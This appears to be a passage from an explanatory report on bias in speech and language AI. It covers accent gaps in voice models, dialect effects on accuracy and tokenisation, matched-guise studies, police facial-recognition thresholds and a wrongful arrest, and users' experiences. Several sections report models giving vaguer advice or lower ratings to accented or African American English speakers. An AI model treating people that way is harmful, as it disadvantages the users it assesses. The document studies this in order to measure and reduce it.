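A speech recogniser only transcribes speech, but a chatbot answers people, and a company can also use it to assess them. If the imaginary bank used a chatbot to handle customers' messages, the chatbot might misunderstand a customer who writes in African American English and give the wrong answer. It might also answer correctly but rate that customer as less reliable than someone who made the same request in Mainstream US English. More training text in the dialect could plausibly fix the wrong answers, but it might not change a learned association between the dialect and unreliability, so the chatbot's answers and its assessments of customers need separate tests.

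Many chatbots also accept speech. Some transcribe it first and pass only the text to a language model, which removes the accent but keeps most of the dialect grammar. Voice models process the audio directly, so a speaker's accent can affect both how the model interprets the words and how it treats the speaker.

### Spoken questions in three languages

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, tested nine voice models on 400 multiple-choice questions. A speech synthesiser read the questions in English, Chinese and Korean, using seven accents, a male and a female voice, and two orders for the answer options. Each question therefore had 28 versions, which made 11,200 in all. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over the voices and orders:

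| Language | Accent | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | American | 80.1% |
| English | British | 79.4% |
| English | Indian | 79.5% |
| Chinese | Beijing | 63.8% |
| Chinese | Northeastern | 62.1% |
| Korean | Seoul | 62.7% |
| Korean | Jeolla | 61.1% |

The model's performance varied far more by language than by accent. It scored about 17 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese or Korean, while its scores for different accents of the same language were less than two points apart. Google has since released newer models, so the size of the language gap may have changed.

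Reversing the order of the answer options lowered Gemini's accuracy by between 0.5 and 6.75 points, depending on the voice. Wei and colleagues also measured how consistently the models answered when one feature of a question changed. Order affected consistency the most, followed by language, while accent and gender had much smaller effects. A test that compared accents without keeping the order fixed could easily mistake an effect of order for one of accent.

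A shortage of training data may explain part of the language gap, but the results don't closely follow the amount of data. Wei and colleagues class English and Chinese as languages with plentiful data and Korean as one with a moderate amount, yet Gemini did about equally well in Chinese and Korean. Faulty audio probably contributed little to the gap. In each language, human checkers listened to a sample of the clips that recognisers had transcribed imperfectly and judged only 6 to 8% of them seriously wrong.

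Speech seems to worsen a weakness the models already have with text. Wei and colleagues compared how much each model's uncertainty about its answers shifted from one language to another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average shift on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.080 with written questions and 0.146 with spoken ones. The other four models in this comparison also shifted more with speech.

### How tokens make some languages dearer and slower

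A program called a tokeniser splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. The program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text and adds that pair to its vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this many thousands of times, so common words end up as single tokens while rare ones stay in pieces. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) gives an example in which "building" might be one token and "buildin'" three.

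If most of the sample is in English, the vocabulary will contain many whole English words and mostly fragments of words from other languages. The writing system also matters, because in the usual encoding an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Hindi letter takes three, so Hindi text needs more merging to become as compact.

Suppose a message takes 130 tokens in English and its translation takes 390. Providers usually charge by the token, so the translation costs three times as much to process. The model writes its replies one token at a time, so a reply with three times as many tokens also takes three times as long. A model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so the user of the second language can include only a third as much material. Yang cites earlier research that found such disparities in cost, speed and quality. These disparities are partly representation bias,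 since a sample with more text in the second language would produce a better vocabulary for it.

Token counts differ much less between dialects of English than between languages. Yang ran seven tokenisers on tweets in African American English and on versions rewritten in Mainstream US English. The African American English tweets needed, on average, about seven more tokens per hundred words. Yang also tested texts that a rule-based program had converted into five dialects. The African American, Appalachian and Chicano versions usually needed more tokens than the originals, but the Indian and Singaporean versions needed fewer. Yang observes that the order of the dialects by token count loosely matches the order of their speakers' incomes. The match may be a coincidence, because the test covered only five dialects and used machine-converted text.

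### Problems written in African American English

Chatbots also give more wrong answers when a question is in African American English. Yang tested models on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both standard and African American English. All the model families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did worse on the African American English versions. In a comparison of nine smaller open models, average accuracy was 3.1 percentage points lower in African American English.

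Yang tested whether tokenisation caused the accuracy gap by making nine open models process the same problems one character at a time, so neither dialect could benefit from having more whole words in the vocabulary. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. How a tokeniser splits the question therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap. But the models had all been trained on ordinary tokens, so the experiment could not rule out that tokenisation contributed to the gap during training.

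Other measurements suggest that the dialect is unfamiliar to the models. Yang found that their average loss, the logarithm of perplexity, was 0.56 higher on African American English, so their perplexity was about 1.75 (e^0.56) times as high. A simple classifier could also identify a problem's dialect from a model's internal representation with at least 99% accuracy. If the latent separation hypothesis of Alloula and colleagues applies to language models, a dialect that the models represent so distinctly should benefit from a larger share of the training data.

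Yang also measured the direction in which each problem would push a model's adjustable numbers during training. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, versions of the same problem in different dialects had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in Mainstream US English. Learning from mainstream text may therefore transfer poorly to the dialect. Poor transfer would give more weight to the term in Rolf and colleagues' scaling law that only a group's own examples can reduce.

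But unfamiliarity alone does not explain the errors. Deleting 15% of the characters from the mainstream version raised perplexity more than the dialect did and changed the direction of learning about as much. Yet none of the character errors or translations Yang tested lowered accuracy by more than 1.2 points. Perhaps the models had seen many typing mistakes in training but little African American English grammar, which would again point to missing data. Some of the rewritten problems may also have been less clear. Yang did not train any models, so the study cannot show how much adding text in the dialect would close the gap.

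### The September 2026 audit of two voice models

Shamsaie and Modarressi used their synthetic voices to audit two commercial voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. Each model heard 120 short texts in 24 voices and four speaking styles, which made 11,520 trials, and answered a comprehension question about each text. The shares of correct answers were:

| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
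|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

The gap in accuracy between the best and worst accents was 5.7 percentage points for OpenAI's model and 4.8 for Google's. Both models were usually right, but each made almost twice as many errors for Mandarin-accented voices as for General American ones. In a shuffling test, accent gaps this large appeared by chance less than once in a thousand times. Both models also did worse for some age groups than for others, with gaps of 3.2 and 2.5 points.

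Wei and colleagues found hardly any difference between accents of English, but they did not test Spanish or Mandarin accents. Their questions also came with four answer options, which can help a model that has misheard a word. The two studies are therefore compatible, since accent may matter little for the main national varieties of English and more for people who learned English as a second language.

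The gaps might differ for real callers, because one Google synthesiser produced all the voices. OpenAI's model also showed a gap, which suggests the problem is not limited to Google's own products, but an unnatural rendering of a Mandarin accent could mislead both models. The accuracy figures also do not separate mishearing from other failures. A model could score lower because it missed a word, or because it gave a worse answer despite transcribing every word correctly.

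Shamsaie and Modarressi also calculated the ratio of how much a model's responses changed when only the voice changed to how much they changed when only the text changed. After subtracting random variation, the ratio was 0.23 for OpenAI's model and 0.19 for Google's. A model that responded only to the words would have a ratio of zero. The ratio does not show whether any group got worse responses, because two different answers can be equally good.

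### An adapter for open speech models

Outsiders cannot alter the commercial models, but Shamsaie and Modarressi tried to reduce the differences between accents in two open speech encoders, which turn audio into lists of numbers. They reasoned that an encoder may mix information about what a person says with how the person sounds. If so, a program that uses the numbers to work out the meaning would also react to the accent.

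They measured this mixing as leakage, Λ. They found eight directions in the encoder's representation that best distinguished the texts and eight that best distinguished the voices, then calculated the angles θ between the two sets:

Λ = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₈) / 8

Λ is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if they coincide. Leakage ranged from 0.29 to 0.56 in the ten encoders examined.

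They also proved that, under a simplified model of the representation, leakage sets a lower limit on differences between groups. Imagine a program that computes a score by giving each number in the representation a fixed weight. Averaged over many such programs and many possible differences between two groups:

average squared gap in score ≥ ρ² · δ² · Λ / 8

δ is the distance between the two groups' average representations, and ρ² is the share of the program's weight that lies in the directions for meaning. If ρ and δ are both 1, reducing Λ from 0.51 to 0.11 would roughly halve the typical gap, from 0.25 to 0.12. These gaps are averages over imagined cases, so they do not predict how well a particular product will work for a particular accent.

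The adapter is a small network that takes the encoder's output and learns to separate text, voice and speaking style. Its training penalises overlap between the three, and each training batch contains the 24 voice profiles in equal numbers. The adapter reduced leakage from 0.51 to 0.11 in Whisper's encoder and from 0.29 to 0.08 in WavLM, an encoder from Microsoft. It also narrowed the gap between accents in how well the representation preserved meaning, from 0.089 to 0.031 for Whisper and from 0.041 to 0.019 for WavLM, on a scale from 0 to 1.

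With the full method, WavLM's accent gap was 0.019. It rose to 0.029 without equal numbers of the voice profiles, and to 0.034 with equal numbers but no penalty for overlap. Balancing the data alone left most of the original gap.

The adapter also helped with real speech. Shamsaie and Modarressi attached a simple recogniser to WavLM and tested it on recordings from the Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus. With the adapter, the word error rate fell from 28.7% to 23.5% for the worst-served accent and from 16.1% to 14.9% for the best-served. The gap narrowed from 12.6 to 8.6 percentage points, and no accent group did worse. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the recordings, because the adapter's training included samples from the study's labelled speech collections. The experiment also tested encoders rather than complete chatbots, so it doesn't show whether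 an adapter would close the gaps in gpt-realtime-2 or gemini-3.1-flash-live.

### Correct transcripts and less helpful advice

A voice model can recognize a speaker's words and still give that speaker a poorer answer. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested three open voice models using cloned voices of 12 people, a man and a woman for each of six accents. The models received the same questions in these voices, with and without hesitations, and gave 2,880 responses. A language model given no information about the speakers then rated each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5.

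Across all responses, the ratings did not differ significantly by accent, but other comparisons found differences. When the judging model compared responses to two accents, those to Eastern European voices lost 192 comparisons and won 142, with the rest tied. Eighteen human raters also found the responses to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly less helpful than those to Mainstream US English voices. They rated the responses to Indian voices highest, so the models did not simply favour native speakers from Britain and the United States.

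Poor transcription is unlikely to explain the differences in helpfulness between accents for two of the three models. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni had word error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% for every accent, and both had their lowest rate for Eastern European voices. The third model, LFM2-Audio, often answered the question when the researchers asked it to transcribe, which makes its error rates hard to interpret. It also had the widest spread in helpfulness between accents, so some of the overall difference may come from a failure to process the speech.

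The less helpful responses were usually polite but vague. Responses rated 1 or 2 had a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for those rated 4 or 5. Only four of the 879 low-rated responses came from Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three models. A better model may therefore give poor advice to fewer callers, even if small differences between accents remain.

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used only one voice for each combination of accent and gender. Their results for Eastern European women, who received the least helpful advice on average, therefore depend on one woman's cloned voice. A different speaker with the same accent might have received more helpful advice.

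### The matched-guise test

Linguists developed the matched-guise test in the 1960s to study listeners' prejudices. In the classic version, one person records the same passage in two accents or languages. Listeners, who think they are hearing two people, rate each speaker for traits such as intelligence or honesty. Because one person made both recordings, any difference in the ratings must come from the listeners' reactions to the accent or language.

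To test a language model, researchers replace the recordings with two texts that have the same meaning in different dialects. They ask the model to describe the writer and compare the probabilities it gives to a trait:

association = log [P(trait | dialect text) / P(trait | mainstream text)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.4% after the dialect text and 0.2% after the mainstream text, the association is log 2, or about 0.69. An association of zero would mean that the dialect made no difference. Researchers average the association over many pairs of texts, because a single pair may differ in ways other than dialect.

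The best-known study of this kind is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024). Although its prompts did not mention race, the models linked African American English with negative traits, matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. The models described Black people much more favourably when asked about them directly. Training on human feedback had reduced open prejudice without removing hidden prejudice. The models tested are now several generations old, so the results are evidence of how such prejudice can arise, but not of how common it is in current chatbots.

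These judgements are more likely to come from associations learned in training than from a shortage of text in African American English. A shortage might cause a model to make more mistakes with the dialect, but it would not obviously lead the model to link the dialect with crime or low-paid work. Text that describes or quotes speakers of the dialect may repeat these stereotypes, and adding more of that text could strengthen the association.

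### Race and prestige in the Dalhousie study

A comparison of African American English with Mainstream US English cannot show whether a model is reacting to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada tried to separate these effects by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. Both are Nigerian, but the standard variety has more prestige. If a model judged Pidgin more harshly than Nigerian Standard English, race alone would not explain the difference.

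Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing one meaning in the four varieties, and gave them to ten open language models. They had the models assess the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate to see whether bias changed as the relationship became closer. They then measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "trustworthy", "capable", "shady" and "unstable", and found that the models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

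The study produced more than half a million scores, but they are not independent because they all come from 260 sets of sentences and ten models. Orji told Dalhousie News that any difference in the responses must come from the dialect, because the meaning is the same. Matching the meaning reasonably rules out content as the cause, but the versions can also differ in formality, length and spelling. Adding a version in casual Mainstream US English would help show whether a model penalises a dialect or informal writing in general.

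Yang found a less consistent pattern in reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people will prefer and then use to adjust chatbots. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to the same problem when only the dialect of the question changed. Eight gave one dialect higher scores on average by a statistically significant margin, but which dialect scored higher depended on the subject. Together, the ten models scored Mainstream US English higher in programming problems and African American English higher in logic and planning problems, and all the effects were small.

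When Yang gave the reward models single words or fragments as answers, those found only in dialect texts scored higher than those found only in mainstream texts. This suggests that the models do not simply penalize dialect words. But the scores do not measure how a model characterizes the writer, so they are only indirect evidence about the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues studied.

### Lower scores for accented speech

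Tests of voice models can be closer to the original matched-guise experiments, because researchers can keep the words fixed and change the accent. In October 2026, *The Cost of Sounding Different*, from the University of Washington, reported tests of four models on speech in five accents, including recordings of 52 human speakers. The models transcribed accented speech well but still gave it lower scores on a scale from one to seven, a worrying result for anyone who uses such models in automated job interviews. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

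If a model gets the words right, a lack of transcribed recordings of the accent is unlikely to be the main reason for a low score. Adding more would improve transcription, which the model can already do, but might not change the scores, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

A learned association or label bias would explain the lower scores better than a shortage of accented speech in the training data. The model may have learned from text that links foreign accents with lower competence, or from ratings by people who scored accented speakers lower than others for the same words. But under-representation could still contribute. If the training data contained few accented speakers in senior jobs, for example, the model might associate success with a mainstream accent even if the data included plenty of accented speech overall.

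An auditor could separate the effect of misheard words from the effect of how a speaker sounds by having the model score the recording, its own transcript of the recording, and a correct transcript. If an accented speaker scored 5.0, 5.4 and 5.5 respectively, transcription errors would account for 0.1 points of the loss and something in the audio for the other 0.4. That could be the accent, but it could also be hesitation, speed or background noise, so the auditor would need to test many speakers with each accent.

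A company could keep a model from reacting to the sound of a voice by transcribing the speech first and scoring only the text. When Wei and colleagues had two voice models transcribe spoken exam questions before answering them, the models' answers became more consistent across accents and between male and female voices. But a transcript preserves dialect grammar, so this would not protect a speaker of African American English from the prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found.

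### Studies with small or mixed effects of accent

Other studies of voice models have found weaker effects, especially in hiring. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on recordings of 406 people, from six first-language groups, reading the same English paragraph. The models had to suggest hobbies, write a story about a person, profile a shopper, cast an actor and assess a job candidate. The researchers scored how much the content of the responses differed between accents, from 0 if every group got the same mix of responses to 100 if the groups' responses had nothing in common.

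The same model can seem fair in one task and react strongly to accent in another. The average score was 12.3 for suggesting hobbies and 2.3 for assessing a job candidate. In the job task, only one of the 12 models had a statistically significant difference between accents, and four scored exactly zero. One of those four, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, scored 22.5 for suggesting hobbies.

These results conflict with *The Cost of Sounding Different* less than they might seem to. All the speakers in the accent tests had learned English as a second language, so Lin, Hirota and colleagues compared their accents with one another and not with a native accent. A model that gave every second-language speaker the same low assessment would score zero. The job candidates read a set paragraph instead of answering an interview question, which gave the models little to assess. The score also counts differences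 whether or not they are harmful, so suggesting hiking instead of cooking counts in the same way as a less favourable assessment.

When the researchers repeated the tests with 24 speakers from another collection, the average score for the job task was again low, at 2.0, but the differences were significant for seven of the 12 models. So a small effect of accent in hiring may be fairly common among these models. Most were small open models, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

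*VoiceBBQ* (2025) compared how two models responded to US and UK accents on spoken questions that test for social stereotypes. Some questions contained enough information to identify the right answer, and on the rest the model was supposed to avoid guessing. In the categories for age, disability, gender, nationality, appearance and race, accent changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points for Qwen2-Audio and by up to about five for LLaMA-Omni. On questions that combined race with social class, LLaMA-Omni's accuracy was 39% with the US accent and 63% with the UK accent when the answer was clear, but 99.7% with the US accent and 84% with the UK accent when it was not. Neither accent was better overall, and since both have high prestige, the comparison provides little evidence about accents that people look down on.

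A model may assess the same recording differently if it also sees a face. In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues paired identical recordings of native speakers with pictures of different people and asked models to assess the speakers' language skills. The pictures' influence differed between English and Korean. Because the audio did not change, a shortage of accented recordings in the training data cannot explain any difference in assessments between pictures, but a learned association between appearance and expected fluency could.

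## Records and accounts from systems in use

Officers can still prevent harm from a wrong match in a police face search by checking the match before they act on it. When the Home Office published the laboratory's results for the Police National Database in December 2025, it said that a trained operator and then an investigating officer look at every match. It also said that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and that officers must always look for something else to support it. It asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, to examine how forces use the searches.

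### How officers treated matches

The inspectorate published its report on 11 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account of the report, some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence. Some acted on matches without making enough other enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied on a match so heavily that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found people searching with blurred images or images containing several faces. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the UK's forces, replied that the police were committed to using the technology responsibly.

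"Some investigators" could mean a few or a large minority, so the findings show that the safeguard sometimes fails but not how often. These failures matter most for Black and Asian people, because the algorithm returns more wrong candidates for them, leaving officers more mistakes to reject.

The inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. That 74%, about 216,000 searches, doesn't show how often police found the right person, because a search that returns only the wrong people also counts. Police also failed to log some searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

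Outside regulators have also had trouble checking the system. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, learned of the algorithm's bias only in late November 2025. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO later audited police forces and found lower compliance for searches of stored images than for live cameras. The ICO asked forces to keep better records and to check for accuracy and bias.

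### The higher threshold that forces rejected

Police chiefs had known about the bias for much longer than the regulator. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe NPCC documents showing that police chiefs received the National Physical Laboratory's findings in September 2024. The findings included a higher risk of wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The NPCC ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the order the following month.

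The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. According to the documents, it reduced bias by race, age and sex, but turned "a once effective tactic" into one that "returned results of limited benefit".

Whether the forces lost useful leads or mostly wrong ones depends on the quality of their photographs. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the share of people correctly found only from 99.0% to 91.9%. If police photographs behaved the same way and the NPCC made a change of about that size, the lower setting would have found the right person in only about 15% of searches (14% × 99.0 / 91.9), even if every match at the higher setting was correct. The remaining 41 of the original 56 percentage points would have been searches that returned only the wrong people.

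But police photographs are often less clear than the volunteers' were, so the higher threshold could have removed many real suspects as well. The 56% and 14% figures are the shares of searches that returned any candidate, right or wrong, so they don't show how many real suspects were lost. Forces could have found out by following up a sample of the extra candidates returned at the lower threshold and counting how many were the right person.

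Wilding and Boffey quote Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, who asks whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. The Home Office answered that trained officers carefully review every result and that it had bought a new algorithm. The inspectorate's findings weaken the claim about careful review by trained officers. In November 2026 the government also announced a new watchdog for police technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

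The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) greatly reduced the bias without adding any photographs to the training data, but then accepted the bias again to get more leads.

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. A face search had matched him with security footage of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Officers held him for almost ten hours and released him at two in the morning.

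Choudhury says the man in the footage was noticeably younger and resembled him only in his curly hair. He also says officers laughed about how little the two looked alike. The BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing* reports that the force apologised for the arrest but denied that racial profiling influenced it. Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software* lists the claims he is pursuing against the force, which are allegations and not court findings. They include false imprisonment and breaches of data-protection law and the Equality Act.

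*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), written by Choudhury's solicitor, describes several warning signs. Choudhury lived about 100 miles from the burglary and had no convictions. His photograph was more than four years older than the crime and was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him once before.

Each photograph added to the database gives the algorithm another chance of a false match, so a wrongful arrest that puts someone's photograph there exposes them to later wrongful arrests. The inspectors found that forces had also kept custody photographs they should have deleted. If police wrongly arrest people of one ethnic group more often, or keep more of their photographs, that group will have more false matches even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

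The algorithm's racial gap probably made a mistake like this more likely. If the false positive identification rate (FPIR) in the laboratory had been as low for Asian men as for white men, Asian men would have had about four-fifths fewer false positives at a threshold of 0.7 and almost none at 0.8. But an algorithm with no racial gap would still mistake some people for others. An officer also had to accept the match before the arrest could happen, and a careful look at the footage might have been enough to reject it.

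### Why arrests do not give an error rate

According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. Choudhury's arrest came about two months later. The earlier count is weak evidence that no wrongful arrests had occurred, because a suspect may never learn that a face search started the investigation, and forces did not log every search.

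Arrest counts also leave out people whom the police only stop or question. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says that officers in London detained him for 30 minutes after a live camera wrongly identified him. They did not arrest him. He took the Metropolitan Police to court, but his case concerns a different system from the national database. Forces searched that database more than half a million times between 2018 and 2024. Wilding and Boffey suggest, based on the number of searches rather than a count of mistakes, that it may have misidentified thousands of people.

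Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would not show how often the algorithm is wrong. For searches where the person is not in the database, roughly:

wrongful arrests = searches × FPIR × share of false positives that lead to an arrest

Suppose police run 10,000 such searches for white suspects, with an FPIR of 2%, and 1,000 for Black suspects, with an FPIR of 10%. The searches produce 200 and 100 false positives, respectively. If 1% of these lead to an arrest, the police will wrongly arrest two white people and one Black person, although the algorithm is five times as likely to return a wrong match for a Black suspect. If officers check matches for Black suspects less carefully, and 4% of the false matches lead to an arrest, they will wrongly arrest four Black people using the same algorithm.

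How often police run face searches on each group depends partly on whom officers suspect. South Wales Police have an app that lets officers photograph a person's face and compare it with custody photographs. Officers scanned 271 people in 2025, and 24% were from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the local population and 11% of people arrested there. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report on data obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Relative to their share of arrests, people from ethnic minorities were about two and a half times as likely as everyone else to be scanned. The force says it is reviewing its approach. Better training data could reduce errors in these scans but would not change whom officers choose to scan.

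The same number of mistakes can also produce very different error rates, depending on whether it is divided by faces scanned or alerts issued. Bot Mutiny mentions a five-month trial of live cameras in Western Australia, where police scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and recorded nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert per 153,000 faces. But if each arrest followed one correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, nine of 131 alerts were wrong, or about 7%. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated their error rate. Neither figure shows whether the errors affected one group more than others.

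The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) that face recognition is too dangerous for police to use, whether or not it is accurate. A more representative training set would therefore not answer this objection.

### Voice technology in four American communities

A failed voice command does far less harm than a wrongful arrest, but speakers usually notice it at once, so researchers can ask them how often it happens and what they do about it. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people who said they spoke an under-represented dialect of English. Participants answered a questionnaire online or in a recorded interview between July 2023 and August 2025. Most of those in Atlanta were Black, and most of those in Tucson were Native American.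 The Gulf Coast group included Black and French Creole speakers, and the Miami Beach group was mainly Caribbean and Hispanic.

More than half (53.5%) chose cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion as one of the problems they had with voice technology, and 27.4% said it made them self-conscious about their speech. Participants could choose several ways of coping when a system failed to understand them:

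| Place | People | Repeated themselves | Imitated the voice assistant | Stopped using the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | 87% | 16% | 48% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | 75% | 26% | 36% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | 84% | 47% | 56% |
| Tucson | 25 | 84% | 28% | 80% |

Many also changed how they spoke. Outside Atlanta, 73% spoke louder, 71% slowed down and 60% chose different words (the Atlanta questionnaire had different options). One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Apple's assistant, Siri. Another said that Siri called the wrong people because it did not recognize names with Black cultural roots. More recordings of the dialect might not fix that problem unless they included those names.

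Some participants blamed themselves even though they believed the developers had not designed the technology for them. A Navajo speaker in Tucson always wondered "what am I doing wrong", and an Atlanta participant reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". Self-blame was most common on the Gulf Coast, where people were also the most likely to accept the failures and carry on. A company that waits for complaints could miss such failures, because customers who blame their own speech have little reason to complain.

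The survey shows what these people experienced, but not how much worse it was than what other people experience. Liang and Wassink had no comparison group of Mainstream US English speakers, who also have to repeat themselves sometimes. They recruited through community centres, flyers, advertisements and word of mouth, so people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. The differences between places are also uncertain, since the 80% in Tucson is 20 of 25 people.

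In an earlier study, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues interviewed and surveyed African American users and found similar frustration and resignation. Because the two studies agree, the results are less likely to come only from how one team recruited its participants. Several people in the newer study blamed a lack of data from speakers like them. They may well be right, but users see only the mistake and can't tell whether it came from missing recordings, a noisy microphone or a poor language model.

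### Phone lines, clinics and job interviews

The results from the four communities combine many kinds of voice technology, so they don't show how often a company's phone line fails these speakers. A company could learn more from its own calls. The imaginary bank could count how often callers repeat themselves, ask for a person or hang up. It would also need to know which dialect each caller spoke and allow for other reasons callers hang up, such as a long queue. If it counted only completed calls, it might record the call from the customer it sent to motor insurance as a success.

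Patients and job applicants may never find out that a system misheard them. When Whisper added "Hyperactivated Antibiotics" to a speaker's account of an illness, researchers noticed because they were comparing the transcript with the recording. A patient whose doctor used such software might never see the note. An applicant in an automated interview would have no reason to repeat a misheard answer more slowly. After a low score, the applicant may learn only that someone else got the job, and would have no reason to suspect that accent played a part.

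A lack of complaints about medical transcription or automated interviews is weak evidence that these systems work equally well for everyone. A complaint shows that one person had a problem, but rarely whether the software caused it. In hiring, for example, an employer may combine the software's score with a recruiter's opinion. To find the cause, an investigator would need the recording, transcript, score and final decision for both successful and rejected applicants.

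### Synthetic voices with different accents

Speech services can also fail people by getting their accent wrong when speaking to them or for them. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested two synthetic speech services, Speechify and ElevenLabs. Both offer ready-made voices and can clone a customer's voice from a recording.

In one survey, 250 people rated how natural and intelligible the ready-made voices were. In another, 250 people compared recordings of real speakers with clones of their voices, without knowing which was which, and judged how well the clone reproduced the accent. The researchers then played 26 people clones of their own voices and interviewed them. The five accent categories were African, American, Australian, British and Indian.

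Michel and colleagues found differences in quality between the accents and concluded that such services could reinforce the advantages of speakers whose accents already have prestige. Each person in the surveys rated only voices with their own accent, so a low score for Indian voices, for example, could mean that the voices were worse or that the Indian listeners were stricter. This method does have an advantage, since an American listener might not notice that a supposedly Nigerian voice sounds wrong to Nigerians.

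The categories are also very broad. Speechify's "African" voices represented Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania, while ElevenLabs offered only Nigerian ones. Developers who use such voices to fill gaps in a speech recogniser's training data could add thousands of recordings labelled "African" and still leave out most African accents, or train the recogniser on inaccurate versions of them.

### Whether poor service leads to missing data

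Developers who train on their own customers' speech could create a feedback loop. If the system works badly for speakers of a dialect, some of them may stop using it, and the next version is then trained on fewer of their recordings. How much harm this does depends on whether the developer keeps the old recordings.

Suppose the bank starts with 500 recordings from callers who speak a minority dialect and 9,500 from everyone else. As in the earlier worked example, each group's error rate is 1 divided by the square root of its number of recordings. Each caller supplies one recording a year. The share of callers who leave each year is ten times their group's error rate, and nobody new joins. The error rates would then be:

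| Year | Minority, latest recordings only | Majority, latest recordings only | Minority, all recordings kept | Majority, all recordings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 1.1% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |

If the bank trains only on the latest year's calls, its service for the minority quickly gets worse. If it keeps every recording, the service improves for both groups and the gap between their error rates narrows from 3.4 to 2.6 percentage points. But the ratio of the minority's error rate to the majority's rises from 4.4 to 5.2, because so many minority speakers have left. These numbers are invented. New customers or recordings from elsewhere could weaken or stop the loop.

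The evidence from real users covers only the first half of the loop. In the four communities, 49.8% of people said they had stopped using the technology when it failed. But the study included only people who reported using voice technology regularly, so many of them had presumably given up on just one device or task. It left out people who had given up completely. Liang and Wassink cite an earlier survey in which about 76% of people who found voice assistants too much trouble said they would never go back to them.

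Neither survey tracked the training data after people left, so the second half of the loop, in which their departure makes the next system worse, is still an inference. To observe it, a developer would have to record how many speakers of each dialect stopped using a product after errors, how their share of the training data changed, and whether the error rate for those speakers rose after retraining. The developer would also need to compare that error rate with the rate for a version trained on data in which their share had not fallen.

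The data can also become less representative when dissatisfied users stay but change how they speak. A Black speaker who uses a "white voice" with Siri still contributes recordings to the data, but they contain less of the dialect that the system needs to learn. Slow, loud and carefully pronounced commands could cause a similar problem, because they may be of little use in training a recogniser to recognise the same people's speech in an ordinary phone call.

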